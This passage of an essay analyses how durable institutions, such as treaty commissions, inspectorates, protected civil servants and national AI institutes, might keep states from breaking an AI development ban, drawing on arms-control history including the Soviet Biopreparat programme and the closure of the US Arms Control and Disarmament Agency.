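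The United States and the Soviet Union created a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972 to handle disputes over the ABM Treaty. It went on meeting after the main nuclear arms talks broke down in late 1983. American delegates complained there about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for years without success, until Gorbachev's government decided to dismantle it. The commission couldn't force a leader to comply, but it gave the United States a place to keep raising the complaint until a Soviet leader was willing to act on it.

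Routine can also work against an agreement. The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001, after 13 years. The Russian missile tests that the United States complained about began several years later, although inspectors limited to declared missile sites might have missed them anyway. Under New START, the two countries carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed them. Restarting a stopped routine takes a political decision, and by the time the pandemic eased, relations were too poor for one.

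After suspending its participation in New START in 2023, Russia said it would still notify the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Both countries benefit from not mistaking a test for an attack, so this may show only that routines survive when they serve both sides.

### Biopreparat and the patience to cheat

The Soviet biological weapons programme had permanent staff, established routines and a near-monopoly on expertise, and it broke the Biological Weapons Convention for about two decades. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972. American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from Britain's draft.

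Three ministries and Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation, together ran 40 to 50 facilities. By 1990 they had tested 13 biological agents and the means to deliver them. Brezhnev and his first two successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, all died in office while the work continued.

According to slides from the University of Maryland (2019), the senior scientists who proposed the expansion in 1971 mainly wanted resources for research in molecular genetics. The defence ministry was unenthusiastic at first and kept partly to its older methods. Yet within a few years, thousands of people had jobs that depended on the breach.

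Gorbachev's Politburo was discussing the Soviet biological weapons programme by November 1986 and set a timetable of about 18 months for destroying the stockpiles. The defence ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions into 1990, and advanced research never stopped. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to end the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg finds that Gorbachev denied the programme existed although he knew it did, and that military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo.

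In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered an end to the biological weapons programme inherited from the Soviet Union and promised to dismiss the officials who had run it. He left them in place, including men who had advised him that January to continue the programme. Russia agreed in September to open its military sites, but its negotiators disputed the terms until the talks ended in 1996. The defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

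The agencies don't deserve all the blame. Brezhnev's leadership chose to cheat, and Gorbachev's country was breaking up when foreign pressure was greatest. Leitenberg calls Yeltsin inept and uninterested. A determined leader with loyal inspectors might have closed the programme, but neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin could rely on the people who reported to him.

Secrecy also kept most employees from objecting. At Vector, a Biopreparat institute that studied viruses, only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared for offensive work. Officials told others that the research was civilian or defensive, although one senior scientist thought anyone could have guessed the truth. An AI laboratory could likewise describe a forbidden training run as safety research. The defection of an institute director in October 1989 finally exposed the Soviet programme, so protecting insiders who report violations might be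 among the cheaper ways to police a ban.

### The agency that Congress closed

In 1961 President Kennedy and Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), whose main job was to argue for arms control. Its director could take a disagreement with the secretary of state directly to the president. The 250-person agency became part of the State Department on 1 April 1999, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999). The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* describes the merger as part of a deal the administration made to get a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

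John Holum, ACDA's last director, helped to design the merger and later judged it a failure. The plan was supposed to preserve both independent access to the president and secure careers for technical experts. Holum says in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that both disappeared. The new structure had only 20 months under President Clinton before George W. Bush took office. John Bolton, the new under secretary in charge of the structure, disliked formal arms control and neglected offices that worked on it. Retirements, departures and slow recruitment then left the department short of specialists.

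George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty 32 months after ACDA closed, but the agency probably couldn't have stopped him. Presidents chose its directors, and Ronald Reagan had appointed critics of arms control. Its influence had also declined well before 1999. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* notes that the most influential arms-control advisers under Reagan and George H. W. Bush worked in the State Department, and that expertise had spread across the government. Holum thinks the State Department's opponents of the 2005–2007 agreement on nuclear cooperation with India might have won better terms if they had been able to take their case to the president, but concedes that the agreement would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway.

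An agency created to protect an AI ban would need time to become established before the other party took power. If the ban began in January 2029, the agency might have only four years.

Reorganisations continued under presidents of both parties. The second Bush administration merged the arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005, and the Obama administration moved several offices back out of the merged bureau in 2010. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reported Secretary of State Marco Rubio's plan to combine the bureaus again, with one assistant secretary instead of two, and to cut the department's US-based staff by 15 percent. In July 2025 the department dismissed more than 1,300 employees. Each change may have had an administrative reason, but people who expect another reorganisation every few years have less reason to build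 careers in verifying treaties.

### Career officials without job security

Officials with long careers lengthen a state's horizon only if they can object without being dismissed. Suppose an official has 20 more years to serve and values each at one unit, so that at a discount factor (δ) of 0.97 those years are worth about 15 units today. By objecting to a breakout, the official loses 0.7 units on average if the chance of dismissal is 5 percent, and 7.4 if it is 50 percent. A colleague with one more year to serve would lose only 0.5 units at a 50 percent chance. Without job protection, the officials with the longest horizons have the most reason to keep quiet.

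Protections for American civil servants have weakened. On 3 June 2026, President Trump made more than 4,800 career positions at-will, so their holders can be dismissed without the usual grounds and appeals, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*. Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds* that the order covers posts in the Defense and State Departments. Heckman (2026) found in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the State Department was looking for more posts to convert by August. An analysis in Lawfare finds many scientific positions on the list, along with lawyers and managers whose work has little to do with policymaking.

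Supporters of the change argue that voters elect a president to set policy and that career staff shouldn't obstruct it. The argument has some force, since the Soviet officials who delayed Gorbachev's timetable were also career staff with their own views. But the change would also let a future president dismiss officials who objected to breaking an AI ban. The rules have changed with the presidency. Trump created the category in October 2020, Joe Biden abolished it in January 2021, and Trump restored it in January 2025. If officials' job security depends on who wins the next election, it can't do much to offset the effect of elections.

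### The AI institutes

National AI institutes already have some of the skills that an inspectorate would need. The American and British governments both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the Trump administration's name for AI. The table compares both institutes with the two closest Chinese bodies.

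| Body | Status | Power over AI developers | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Part of the Commerce Department | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | $11.0 million a year; $28.0 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Part of the science and technology ministry | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | About £66 million a year in 2025 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of universities and research institutes | None | Relies largely on its members' staff |
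| Cyberspace Administration of China | Party and state regulator | Can keep generative AI services from the public | National regulator with provincial offices |

The American figures come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by officials of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the center. The extra $17 million would be a large increase for a small body, but Congress hadn't approved it when the officials spoke in June. As of 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* described six teams, working on subjects from cyber capabilities to chemical and biological risks, and none was hiring.

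The center's directors have served for much less time than presidents do. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complains in a letter that the administration removed Collin Burns four days after he took charge in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, which Axios confirmed with the Commerce Department (*Scoop*, 2026). The center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

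The center has also become less independent. In October the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had written to both men in June about reports that the center had orders to stop publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The center issued some findings on Chinese models that summer, including a joint assessment with the British institute, but ABC News reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research.

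Moving closer to the White House might give the center more influence while this president wants its advice, but a new president could replace the arrangement on the first day. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether the center should become a separate agency. A firmer legal basis would make the center harder to close, although Congress closed ACDA, which had one.

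The British institute began under a Conservative government and survived Labour's victory in July 2024. Like the American center, it can't compel companies to cooperate, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* judges it more influential within its own government. It works with Britain's cybersecurity agency, and recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that it found and none that the American center found. Better funding and steadier political support may explain much of the difference. Companies could still withdraw its access, and under an AI ban they might have violations to hide.

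China has no close equivalent. The AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together leading research institutions and mostly represents Chinese expertise to foreigners, but it has no authority to inspect anyone. Companies must pass the Cyberspace Administration's security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public. These reviews have concentrated on political content, and they don't cover training runs in military laboratories. The Cyberspace Administration would have staff and legal powers to build on, but it answers to the Communist Party's leaders, so it couldn't hold Xi Jinping to a promise he had decided to break.

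### Where the agency's money comes from

A long-lived agency makes a state more likely to keep an AI ban if the agency's mission and budget depend on the ban, and less likely if they depend on the forbidden work. The IAEA would have few inspections to do if governments abandoned their safeguards agreements. Full compliance with the biological weapons treaty would have ended most of the work of Biopreparat, the Soviet agency that developed biological weapons.

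An agency's incentives can change if its funding does. American and European programmes later paid to convert the facilities of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, and foreign visitors confirmed that the scientists there were doing legitimate civilian research. The three defence ministry laboratories remained closed to foreign visitors. The civilian institutes may have been easier to open from the start, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the money. Still, an AI ban that left thousands of engineers in government laboratories without other work would create a lobby for breaking it.

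Nobody has measured how large the effect might be. If an effective inspectorate lowered the risk of exit from 10 to 5 percent per presidential term, the chance of a ban surviving five terms would rise from 59 to 77 percent. If an agency that wanted to resume forbidden development instead raised the risk from 10 to 15 percent, the chance would fall from 59 to 44 percent.

An agency that depends on the ban would have its own biases. Its officials might overlook a violation because exposing it could end the agreement, or oppose relaxing the limits after the danger has passed. Holum points to a related conflict in the State Department, where the same assistant secretary often decides both whether to close a deal and whether it can be verified. It would help to separate inspectors from negotiators and to fund the inspectors for several years at a time, whatever they find.

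The American center's current incentives favour AI development. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. NIST justified the proposed increase in the center's budget partly by the need for American dominance over foreign competitors in AI. The center's staff could use the same technical skills to enforce a ban, but Congress would first have to make their budget depend on keeping the ban in place.
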